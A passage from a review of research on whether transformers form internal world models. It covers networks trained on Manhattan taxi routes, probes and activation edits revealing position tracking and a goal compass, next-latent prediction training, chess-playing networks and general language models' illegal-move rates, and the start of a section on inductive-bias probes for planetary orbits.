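Vafa and colleagues took New York taxi records for early 2014, kept the rides within Manhattan, and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest point on a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. Each route became a sequence of tokens: the origin, the destination, compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. The network can work out the current intersection only from the origin and the directions so far, because it gets no coordinates or street names. A state is the current intersection plus the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states.

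The taxi records give only the two ends of each ride, so the researchers had to fill in the turns. They did this in two ways, and built a third set of routes without using the rides:

- **Shortest paths** take the shortest legal route between the two points. This gave 2.9 million routes and 120 million tokens.
- **Noisy shortest paths** imitate traffic. The researchers lengthened every street by a random amount, in 50 different versions, and took the shortest route in each. This gave 31 million routes and 1.7 billion tokens.
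- **Random walks** start at a random intersection and take random exits for 3 to 100 moves, and the last intersection counts as the destination. This gave 91 million routes and 4.7 billion tokens.

Vafa and colleagues trained two transformers on each set, one with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and analysed whichever predicted unseen routes better. This was the smaller transformer for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets. The table shows the results, with detours defined as in the Othello tests.

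| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
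| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Valid routes, 75% adversarial detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

All three networks do very well on legal turns and probes. They can also plan routes between pairs of places that never occurred together in training, and 97 percent of the shortest-path network's routes between such pairs were the true shortest path. The networks differ sharply on the other tests. The random-walk network distinguishes different states almost perfectly but passes the compression test only half the time, and the other two networks do badly on both.

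Some of the low distinction scores may reflect a preference for efficient turns, like the preference for good moves in championship Othello, but such a preference can't explain the detour results. The shortest paths average about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1 percent, roughly a third of routes contain a detour. About 30 percent of the shortest-path network's routes failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route fail.

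It is puzzling that the random-walk network can handle a detour at every tenth turn but still fails half of the compression pairs. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after each pair of histories, its compression score was 1.00, so the disagreements appear further along the continuations.

### The reconstructed street map

To show what such failures imply, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a map that would fit each network's routes. They had the network generate routes between 6,400 sampled pairs of intersections, and kept all the real intersections on the map. Their algorithm follows each route along real streets until the route takes a turn that does not exist. It then adds a false street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one that lets the rest of the route continue furthest. The algorithm also limits street length and the number of exits at each intersection to keep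 the map from becoming arbitrary.

The resulting map for the random-walk network is tangled. Some streets run in a direction that contradicts their label, such as one marked northwest that runs east, and others would need flyovers to cross other streets.

Vafa and colleagues ran a control to test whether a few errors in otherwise correct routes could produce the same messy map. They took correct routes and changed one direction label in 20 percent of them, matching the share of the network's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these altered routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one drawn from the network's routes. They concluded that the network does not simply have a correct map and make a few transcription errors.

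The control rules out isolated errors, where the rest of the route is still correct after a changed label. But a driver with a perfect map can also be mistaken about the current corner and make a run of turns that would suit some other corner. An algorithm that takes those turns as evidence about streets will draw many streets that don't exist, so one can't tell from the routes alone whether the driver has a bad map or is lost.

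### Intersections and streets in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk network to find out which it was. They recorded the network's activations on many training routes and averaged them separately for each intersection. Subtracting the overall average gives a direction for each intersection $v$:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c},$$

where $c_v$ is the average activation vector at $v$ and $\bar{c}$ is the average over all intersections. To decode the position on a new route, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this gave the right intersection 99.7 percent of the time. Counted by place, 99.6 percent of intersections decoded correctly on at least nine visits in ten.

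A map needs the streets between places as well as the places themselves. The researchers fitted one linear probe for each of the eight compass directions, to predict from the current activations which intersection a move in that direction would reach. At intersections left out of the fitting, the probes' predictions were correct 89.2 percent of the time, out of more than 4,500 candidates, compared with 0.03 percent when the researchers shuffled the answers. In another test, they inserted the activation direction for one intersection, fed the network a move, and checked which intersection's activation direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of streets. The evidence for streets is good but clearly weaker than the evidence for intersections.

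Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network uses this record with an edit they call teleportation. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, each one move from the same destination but in different directions. When the route reached $X$, they subtracted 1.5 times the direction for $X$ from the activations and added 1.5 times the direction for $T$, once, at layer 11. If the network uses the record, its next move should be the one that reaches the destination from $T$. The network made that move in 93 percent of a set of 200 such scenes, compared with 8 percent when the researchers used the directions of random intersections and none without an edit. Across all 24,877 scenes they could construct, the average probability of the correct move from $T$ rose from 10 to 57 percent. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes.

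### The goal compass

Knowing the current corner and its exits is enough to make legal turns, but not to reach a destination. For that, the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted activations into 16 groups by the compass bearing of the destination, $\theta_b$, and averaged each group to get a vector $\mu_b$. They then combined the averages into two axes:

$$v_{\cos} = \sum_b \cos(\theta_b)\,\mu_b, \qquad v_{\sin} = \sum_b \sin(\theta_b)\,\mu_b.$$

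The angle of the network's activations in the plane of these axes gives the bearing of the destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers set this angle to a chosen bearing for up to 12 moves, the route followed that bearing, again with a median error of 18 degrees.

Removing the compass left more than 99 percent of moves legal, but the share of routes that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent. Removing a random plane of the same size had no such effect. A test that checked only whether moves were legal would have missed this damage.

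The network also keeps a running estimate of its position instead of working it out from the origin each time. When the researchers erased the position information at earlier tokens on routes of about 30 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Subtracting the vectors that represent the past moves left it at 99.0 percent. So the network computes its current position mainly from its recent positions, and an error in one of them can affect later steps.

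### How a wrong intersection wins

The residual stream of this network has 1,600 dimensions but has to hold directions for more than 4,500 intersections. These directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the network stores them in superposition. They are more crowded than they need to be, since 244 dimensions account for 90 percent of their variation. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees.

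A little geometry shows why this matters. Let $u_T$ be the direction for the true intersection, scaled to length one, and write the activations as

$$h = a\,u_T + n,$$

where $a$ is the strength of the position signal and $n$ is everything else, at right angles to $u_T$. The true intersection then has a score of $a$. A wrong intersection $W$, at an angle $\theta$ to the true one, has a score of $a\cos\theta + n \cdot u_W$. The wrong one wins when

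$$n \cdot u_W > a\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

At 48 degrees, the right-hand side is about a third of $a$, so a stronger signal can withstand more interference. In brief errors that the network recovered from, the median signal strength was 360, so a neighbour at this angle would need about 120 units of interference to win. In the worst failures, the median was 171, and 57 units would be enough. Even in the milder cases, typical interference along any one direction was 56 units, and with thousands of directions, some will be well above that.

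Many of these mistakes do no harm because the network represents intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal moves. For 91 percent of intersections, the direction was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. If the network confuses two corners where a taxi can go only north or east, the next move is still legal, and the record of recent positions can then correct the error.

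The protection fails when interference brings in a more distant direction. In the errors the network recovered from, the mistaken intersection typically allowed all the same moves as the true one. In a group of errors that ended in an impossible turn, the median overlap between their allowed moves was only a third.

Beckmann and colleagues classified 1,681 impossible turns. In 25 percent, an intersection somewhat similar to the true one scored highest. In 24 percent, the true intersection still scored highest, but weaker signals from other intersections promoted the illegal move. In 29 percent, the position signal had become so weak that an almost unrelated intersection scored highest. Another 16 percent involved a separate signal that normally makes the network stop, along with unusually high interference. In most of the rest, the network happened to sample a very improbable token.

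Edits support this account. Weakening the position signal and adding interference made the network produce illegal moves from states where it had been right. In failures of the first kind, clearing the interference removed 80 percent of the probability the network assigned to illegal moves, and strengthening the true signal removed 56 percent.

### Why the tests trigger these failures

The pairs of intersections used for the reconstructed map are a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training routes. Because the network learned from random walks, its routes also wander, so it is often still far from its destination late in a route. States at least 60 moves into a route and at least 20 moves from the destination make up 0.1 percent of states on ordinary routes and 5.4 percent in this test. These states, where the position signal is especially weak, account for 57 percent of the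 routes that leave the street network.

When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test, only 8.5 percent of routes contained an impossible turn, even under these conditions. About a tenth broke no rule of the street network but stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves.

Detours have a similar effect. A single forced turn weakens the position signal no more than a turn the network chooses itself. But the adversarial test forces the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, and that turn usually leads away from the destination. After enough of these turns, the route is long and still unfinished.

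Results on the compression test depend heavily on the distance to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues kept the same pairs of 12-move routes, each pair meeting at the same intersection, and changed only the destination. The share of pairs that passed fell from 98 percent when the destination was one to four moves away to 17 percent when it was 61 to 99 moves away. The position decoded correctly after both routes in all but one of 420 cases, so the drop reflects the difficulty of the remaining route.

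A high compression score can also be misleading, because a network can predict the same wrong continuation for two different histories. Early in the training of a smaller network, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.40 when fewer than 2 percent of its routes stayed on real streets.

Finally, the researchers reinforced the correct position by adding the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move. Compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, the share of routes completed under adversarial detours rose from 63 to 72 percent, and the share free of impossible turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. These gains show that the later layers can use a clear position signal well. Because the experimenter has to supply the correct position, the edit helps diagnose the problem but doesn't fix the network. It also removed only about a third of the compression failures, so either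 the added signal was too weak or something other than a lost position also contributes.

### What remains of the original finding

Vafa and colleagues judge recovery by a model's outputs. By that standard the random-walk network has not recovered Manhattan, and the reanalysis doesn't change this. But their further conclusion that the network's internal map is incoherent does not hold for this network. Different routes to an intersection lead to the same reading of the current location, so the network's record is coherent, though it is not robust on long and unusual routes.

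The difference may not matter much in practice, since a navigation service that sends drivers down streets that don't exist is unreliable whether its map is wrong or it tracks the car's position poorly. It matters more for fixing the problem. Correcting a bad map requires better evidence about the streets, whereas a weak position signal might improve with training on longer and more unusual journeys.

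When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same decoding method to the other two networks, only 12.7 percent of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1 percent in the noisy one decoded correctly at least 90 percent of the time. This looks incompatible with the results of Vafa and colleagues, whose probes identified the correct intersection more than 90 percent of the time in both networks.

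Two differences between the measurements explain most of the gap. First, the probe figure is an average over positions, while the newer figure counts only the intersections that pass a strict threshold. If every intersection decoded correctly 85 percent of the time, the average would be 85 percent and the count would be zero. Second, training a probe can find whatever combination of activations best separates the intersections, while the newer method uses only average activations. On the shortest-path network, a trained probe was right 92.3 percent of the time on new routes, compared with 53.9 percent for the averages.

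The shortest-path network therefore contains the position, but not as clearly separated directions. Teleportation also worked less often with the probe's directions (20.5 percent of scenes) than with directions based on averages (35.5 percent), even though the averages decoded the position much less accurately. Probe accuracy was high for all three networks even though their representations were very different.

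The shortest-path and noisy networks did learn a working goal compass. Steering it changed their heading with median errors of 26 and 23 degrees, not much worse than the random-walk network's. They seem to have learned which way to go without reliably tracking where they are. That would be enough to produce efficient routes, but it wouldn't help them after a detour.

### Training data, size and amount of training

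Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on five networks. The first three come from Vafa and colleagues. The last two come from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, and both learned from random walks, one with an extra training objective. The token counts include repeated passes through the data. The detours are adversarial and occur at a rate of 75 percent.

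| Measure | Shortest paths, 89M | Noisy shortest paths, 1.5B | Random walks, 1.5B | Random walks, 88M | Random walks, 88M, extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | not reported | 8.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 28.4 billion | 28.4 billion |
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
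| Next intersection found by probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Routes without an impossible turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Routes completed under detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The most useful comparison is between the two networks with 1.5 billion parameters. They have the same design, and the noisy network processed nearly twice as many tokens in training, yet it does far worse on every measure. Neither size nor the total amount of training can explain the gap. The random walks did include three times as many different routes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of distinct examples. It is still a cleaner test of the training data's effect than the Othello networks provided.

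The choice of training routes plausibly explains the difference. The shortest route between two points skips legal streets that would lengthen the trip, so a network can predict such routes well without learning that those streets exist. A random walk eventually takes every exit from an intersection, arriving from every direction, so a network has to learn which exits exist to predict the next turn.

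Among the random-walk networks, the one with 88 million parameters made fewer impossible turns and completed more detours than the one with 1.5 billion. Its recorded position was wrong at 0.6 percent of steps on difficult routes, compared with 1.5 percent for the larger network. However, the smaller network had trained on six times as many tokens and has as many layers as the larger one, so the result does not show that small networks are better at this task.

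The network also learns these abilities at different times. Beckmann and colleagues trained another copy of the smaller design and tested it during training. After 3,000 updates, the directions for 98 percent of intersections already gave exactly the right set of legal moves, but only 22 percent of intersections could be decoded reliably, a figure that rose to 95 percent by 30,000 updates. The network learned what kind of intersection it was at before it learned which one, and this order may have produced the packing by legal moves.

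### Next-latent prediction

A different approach is to change what training rewards. Ordinary next-token training gives a transformer no direct reason to summarise the past, because attention lets it look up any earlier token again when it needs one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a second task. Let $h_t$ be the network's final activation vector after token $t$. A small extra network $p$ receives $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$ and has to predict the vector that the transformer will produce one step later:

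$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

In the Manhattan experiment, it continues in this way for eight steps, with each prediction as the input to the next. The training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \ell\big(\hat{h}_{t+i},\, h_{t+i}\big) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{match}},$$

where $L_{\text{token}}$ is the usual next-token error and $\ell$ measures the distance between the predicted and actual vectors. $L_{\text{match}}$ is a smaller term that asks both vectors to give the same next-token probabilities. The extra network has no access to earlier tokens, so it can succeed only if $h_t$ already contains what it needs. After training, the researchers discard it and run the transformer as usual.

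The paper proves that if both tasks succeed perfectly, $h_t$ contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. This follows because $h_t$ gives the probabilities for the next token, $h_t$ and that token give $h_{t+1}$, and so on to the end of the sequence. But the theorem doesn't guarantee coherence in the sense used here, because a vector that stored the complete history would also satisfy it, and two routes to the same corner would then have different vectors. Experiments are needed to test whether the network gives such routes the same vector.

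The paper compared this method with ordinary training on random walks, using the same 88-million-parameter design. The method raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and, with random detours at a rate of 75 percent, raised the share of valid routes from 85 to 95 percent. It also reduced the number of dimensions the final activations effectively occupy from 160 to 53. False streets in the reconstructed map became sparse and mostly short-range. A simpler method, in which the network predicts several future tokens at once, did equally well on detours but scored only 0.64 on compression.

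These scores are not comparable with the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues reported. They come from destinations within 50 moves, while the original test allowed up to 100, and compression falls steeply with distance. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the same two networks with the original code, compression was 0.523 with ordinary training and 0.556 with the extra objective. The extra objective's advantage under adversarial detours was one percentage point.

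The clearest improvement is in the map. The probe for the next intersection was right 94.8 percent of the time, up from 81.9 percent, as expected from an objective that rewards predicting where a move leads. The recorded position was also wrong less than half as often on difficult routes. But when it was wrong, the network recovered within five moves in 77 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent after ordinary training.

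Changing the training objective helps much less when a network learns only from shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer network of the original design for 30 passes through that data. Ordinary training gave a compression score of 0.108, almost exactly the original result. They also trained a version to predict eight tokens at once, with terms added to the objective that pull its predictions towards the activations the network produces later on the true route. Compression rose to 0.143, and the share of valid routes at a detour rate of 1 percent rose from 69 to 73 percent. The current-intersection probe improved from 93 to 97 percent.

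## Chess: specialised models and general language models in the same game

Chess allows a closer comparison between small and large models than Othello does. Researchers have trained small networks only on chess games and have also tested general language models, whose training text contains a tiny proportion of chess. The rules are the same for both, and a program can check whether any move is legal.

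Most chess moves only shift a piece from one square to another, so updating the board is easier than in Othello. Finding the legal moves is harder, because a player has to know which kind of piece stands on a square, whether anything blocks its path, and whether moving it would leave the player's king open to capture.

### Reading the board from a network's predictions

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used a network's predicted moves, rather than its activations, to test whether it tracks the board. They wrote each move as a start square and an end square, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. After a list of moves, they added only a start square, such as "f1", and looked at which end square the network predicted. If a bishop is on f1, predicting g1 suggests that the network represents the wrong piece on f1, because bishops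 move diagonally. If a pawn of the same colour is on g2, predicting g2 suggests that the network has not tracked the pawn.

They also trained the model in a way that let them test whether it tracked where pieces were. During training, they put a letter for the type of piece before a random 15 percent of moves. They could then end an ordinary move list with "N", for knight, and see which square the model predicted.

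The network had 12 layers and about 85 million parameters. After training on 200,000 games, it named a correct start square in 100 percent of 1,000 test positions when asked about the type of piece that moved next in the real game, and in 99.6 percent when asked about another type. A version trained without the letters predicted a legal end square 97.7 percent of the time for the piece that moved in the real game and 91.9 percent for a different piece. With only 15,000 training games, these last two figures were 74.0 and 65.5 percent.

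The table shows the main kinds of illegal end square in 1,000 positions, for the piece that actually moved.

| Error | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piece cannot move that way | 168 | 16 | 1 |
| Another piece blocks the path | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| The move leaves the player's king in check | 40 | 25 | 12 |

The network soon learned which piece stood on a square. Errors that depend on several pieces at once declined more slowly. They are also harder to interpret, because the network may have misplaced one of the pieces or failed to combine information about them.

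The amount of training data mattered more than the size of the network. A 24-layer network did worse than the 12-layer one when trained on 15,000 games (67.8 percent of its moves were legal) and only slightly better when trained on 200,000 (98.2 percent).

### A linear code for the board and for skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked directly at the activations of two networks he had trained to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. The smaller network, with 25 million parameters, made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time, and the larger, with 50 million, did so 99.8 percent of the time. Against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated at about 1300 on the Elo scale used for human players, the smaller network scored 46 percent and the larger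 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.1 percent accuracy in the smaller network and 99.6 percent in the larger one, compared with about 75 percent in untrained copies. At 99.6 percent, about one square is wrong in every four boards.

To test whether the networks used this record, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for it from the activations, leaving the move list unchanged. Without the edit, about 41 percent of the networks' moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the networks still moved it. With the edit, 90 percent of the smaller network's moves and 92 percent of the larger network's moves were legal on that board. The edits also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct, which may explain part of the remaining error.

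These networks were trained on human games, like the weak Othello network trained on championship games, but on about 120 times as many. Training on human games can therefore give a network an accurate and usable record of the board if there are enough games.

The networks also represented how good the players were. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent in untrained copies. This representation helps explain why the larger network's score against Stockfish fell from 70 to 17 percent when games began with 20 random moves. Karvonen computed a "skill" direction by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. Adding it to the network's activations raised the score in these games to 43 percent.

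The skill direction contains no information about where the pieces are, yet adding it recovered half of the loss. The probe classified 99.4 percent of games with random openings as games between weak players, so the network was probably predicting the bad moves such players would make. Poor play on a strange board is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost track of the pieces. Illegal moves are better evidence, because even weak players rarely make them.

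### Opponents that provoke illegal moves

A network that almost always makes legal moves in ordinary games can still make illegal ones against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each. The best made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time on test games. The researchers then built an opponent that chooses, from its legal moves, the one after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

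In games that started from openings in the training data, this opponent forced an illegal move 97 percent of the time against a network trained on 10 million random games, and about 38 percent of the time against one trained on 16 million Lichess games. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in 67 percent of games against the first network and 11 percent against the second.

This is the opposite of the pattern in Othello and Manhattan, where random training data produced the more robust networks. This may be partly because failures are counted per game rather than per move. A network that has learned to play well can checkmate a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer turns in which to make a mistake. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the Lichess network also tends to steer games back to familiar positions. When they began games with 30 random moves by each player, the network's failure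 rate rose to 86 percent against the searching opponent and 50 percent against the random one.

Balogh and Jelasity also fitted linear probes to the last layer to decode the board, and had another opponent choose moves that would maximise the probes' errors. This opponent was surprisingly weak at forcing illegal moves. When it did force one from the Lichess network, the move was legal on the decoded board only 19 percent of the time. In the other 81 percent, the move was illegal on the decoded board too, but the network still chose it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their networks.

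The two studies looked at different layers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Karvonen's edits. When Karvonen edited only the fifth layer of his eight-layer network, 86 percent of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 43 percent when he edited only the last layer, which is hardly better than no edit. By the last layer, the network has probably already used its representation of the board to choose a move, so what a probe finds there may be left over, even if the network relied on that representation in the middle layers.

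### When the prompt contains the position

All of these networks had to work out the board position from a list of moves. Researchers can remove that task by giving the model the current position, usually in FEN, a one-line code that uses letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The model then only has to read the position and apply the rules.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million chess positions, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. They excluded from the training data positions that can arise only when a pawn becomes another piece, such as a board with three white queens. All of the network's moves were legal on ordinary positions, as were 97.2 percent on boards with extra pieces of one type and about 96.5 percent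 on starting positions with the back row shuffled. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2 percent were legal. In 1,000 unusual puzzles, the network made four illegal moves, all with pieces that had to stay where they were to protect the king.

General language models did much worse on unfamiliar positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested them on 500 positions from common openings, 500 reached after ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces placed at random. The table shows how often two models suggested an illegal move in March 2026, with reasoning set to the lowest level available.

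| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Claude's last figure is partly due to the test's limit on answer length. Claude reached the limit in 40 percent of the random placements, often before giving a move. Without those answers, 54.3 percent of its moves were illegal.

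In tests from September and October 2025, OpenAI's newer models suggested illegal moves less often than its older ones. Across all three kinds of position, the rate was 74.7 percent for GPT-3.5, 41.5 percent for GPT-4o and 33.8 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. On random placements, however, all three models suggested illegal moves at least 70 percent of the time.

These positions did not come from a game, so the errors cannot be explained by the models losing track of one. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from familiar positions and lack a robust representation of chess. But placing pieces randomly also makes the task harder, for example because it can leave the player in check with very few legal moves. Mészáros and colleagues used different unusual boards, so the two sets of scores do not show exactly how far general models lag behind a specialised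 one.

### Reasoning before the move

Reasoning reduces these errors considerably. Pleiss and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. They scored each move by how much it worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, with a maximum of 1,000, and counted each illegal move as 1,000. On random placements, the average loss was 299 per move, so at most 30 percent of moves were illegal, compared with at least 70 percent with minimal reasoning.

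To achieve this improvement, GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per random placement, compared with 3,400 per common opening. Pleiss and colleagues note that the relative gain per token was much smaller on the random boards and suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. That conclusion seems too strong, since the absolute gain was largest on the boards that the model could not have memorised.

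Models that reason also do better over whole games. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7 percent of their games and lost 71.9 percent by failing to produce a valid action. Reasoning models won 45.4 percent and lost 24.4 percent that way. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves at any time, so many of these failures probably had more to do with following instructions than with knowing the board.

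How a prompt presents the game can matter as much as the information in it. When Kolasani and colleagues replaced their usual board diagram with FEN, OpenAI's o4-mini's score rose from 73 to 95 percent, while Grok 3 Mini's hardly changed. Removing the option to ask for legal moves lowered Grok's score from 62 to 37 percent but raised o4-mini's to 87 percent. With 30 games per setting, small differences mean little, but these are large and in opposite directions.

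*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that language models trained further on chess, by contrast, performed about equally well with FEN and with a list of past moves as input. But they did much better when they answered in standard notation, such as "Nf3", than when they gave start and end squares, perhaps because standard notation is more common in web text.

At least one reasoning model seems to have little trouble working out the board from past moves. In *ChessArena* (2025), OpenAI's o3 played both normally and "blindfold", meaning without sight of the board. Among the answers that the testers' program could read as moves, about 3 percent were illegal in normal play and 2 percent in blindfold play. The comparison is rough because the program could not read half of o3's answers in normal play.

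The latest scores, from 28 July 2026, are second-hand. They come from *ChessBench* (2026), in which Anthropic's Claude summarised a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's coherence score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. The scores were 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5, 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.764 for Claude Fable 5. Neither share can be lower than their product, so at least 91.5 percent of GPT-5.4's games contained no illegal move.

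This is close to the expected result for Karvonen's larger network. If that network makes a legal move 99.8 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it should get through about 92 percent of 40-move games without an illegal move. The comparison is rough because the conditions differ, but it suggests that the best general models had become about as reliable as a 50-million-parameter network trained only on chess. The highest Elo rating on the leaderboard was 1149, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

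### Comparing a written board with the true one

Another way to test a model without access to its activations is to have it write down the position. Counting incorrect squares is a poor way to score the answer, because some mistakes matter far more than others. If only a king is missing, more than 98 percent of the squares are correct, but the game cannot continue from that position.

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, instead compare what can happen next on the two boards. Let $S$ be the true position and $\tilde S$ the one the model wrote. A program plays $m$ random legal moves from $\tilde S$ and checks whether the same moves would be legal from $S$. Repeating this many times gives

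$$p_m = \Pr\big(\text{a random line of } m \text{ moves from } \tilde S \text{ is legal from } S\big).$$

This is a form of precision. Starting from $S$ and checking against $\tilde S$ gives the matching recall, which falls when moves that are really possible are impossible on the written board. The method resembles the distinction test of Vafa and colleagues, but it needs no probability threshold because it compares two explicit boards.

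The researchers gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 Lichess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the position in FEN. For four-move lines, precision fell from about 0.6 when the game was cut off after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50. If each move in a line were equally likely to be legal, the precision per move would fall from about 88 to 35 percent.

Writing out the board before choosing a move would therefore help GPT-4o little late in a game, because the written board would usually be wrong. This result may not apply to newer models or to models that reason before answering. Harang and colleagues also note that scores depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and that a model may fail to write the position correctly even if it has tracked it.

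### Three explanations of an illegal move

A model that makes an illegal move may have no record of the board, a wrong record, or a correct record that it fails to use. In small networks, researchers can tell these cases apart. Karvonen's probes and edits show that his networks keep a record of the board and use it. To find out whether a particular error comes from a wrong record, researchers can check whether the illegal move would be legal on the board that a probe decodes.

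Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that the cause of illegal moves depends on the amount of training data. In their networks trained on 500,000 games, 26 to 58 percent of the illegal moves in this test were legal on the decoded board, so a wrong board could explain many of them. In most of the networks trained on larger sets, the share was below 20 percent, so failure to use the board is the better explanation. The Manhattan network differed from both groups because its record of the current position often became weak or wrong just before an impossible turn.

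With production models, researchers can only change the prompt and see which errors disappear. If a model plays legally when given the position but not when given only the moves, it probably failed to track the position through the moves. If the errors remain, as they did on the random placements, the model may have misread the position or failed to apply the rules. Misreading is plausible with FEN, since the model has to count empty squares to locate each piece. Asking what stands on each square before asking for a move would help to separate these possibilities, though a correct answer would not prove that the model used the same information to choose its move.

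*ChessArena* tested Qwen3-8B-Chess, a language model with eight billion parameters and extra training on chess. The model made illegal moves 30.7 percent of the time without a list of legal moves and 0.2 percent of the time with one. A model can copy a move from the list without knowing the position or the rules, so the improvement is compatible with all three explanations.

Anyone can examine the activations of open-weight models. Kolasani and colleagues included several of these models but studied only their outputs. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, lost 60 percent of its games by failing to produce a valid action. Researchers could learn whether such a model represents the board when it makes an illegal move by fitting Karvonen's probes to it during a game and repeating his edits in its middle layers.

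## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the underlying law

The Othello, Manhattan and chess experiments mostly tested networks on the task they were trained on. A network that represents the state should also learn new tasks more easily when they depend on that state. Keyon Vafa, who led the Manhattan study, tested this with Chang and other colleagues in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using planetary orbits, Othello and a simple line of positions.

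The idea for the orbit experiment comes from the history of astronomy. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also covers tides and cannonballs. Both models worked well on the original task, as Vafa explained in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), but Newton's ideas also worked on new tasks.

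### The inductive bias probe

Countless rules can fit any small set of examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of those rules rather than others. A network that has learned the state should tend to learn rules that depend only on the state.

To measure this, Vafa and colleagues label each state 0 or 1 by coin toss. They then fine-tune a copy of the network (train it a little further) on 100 labelled sequences and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this 100 times with new copies and new labels. The probe measures which sequences get the same answers, not whether the answers are right.

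Take a lift with three floors that starts on floor 1. Suppose four fine-tuned copies give these answers for three histories:

| History | Floor | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| up, up, down | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| up, up | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the answer to sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the state that $x$ leads to. The two scores are

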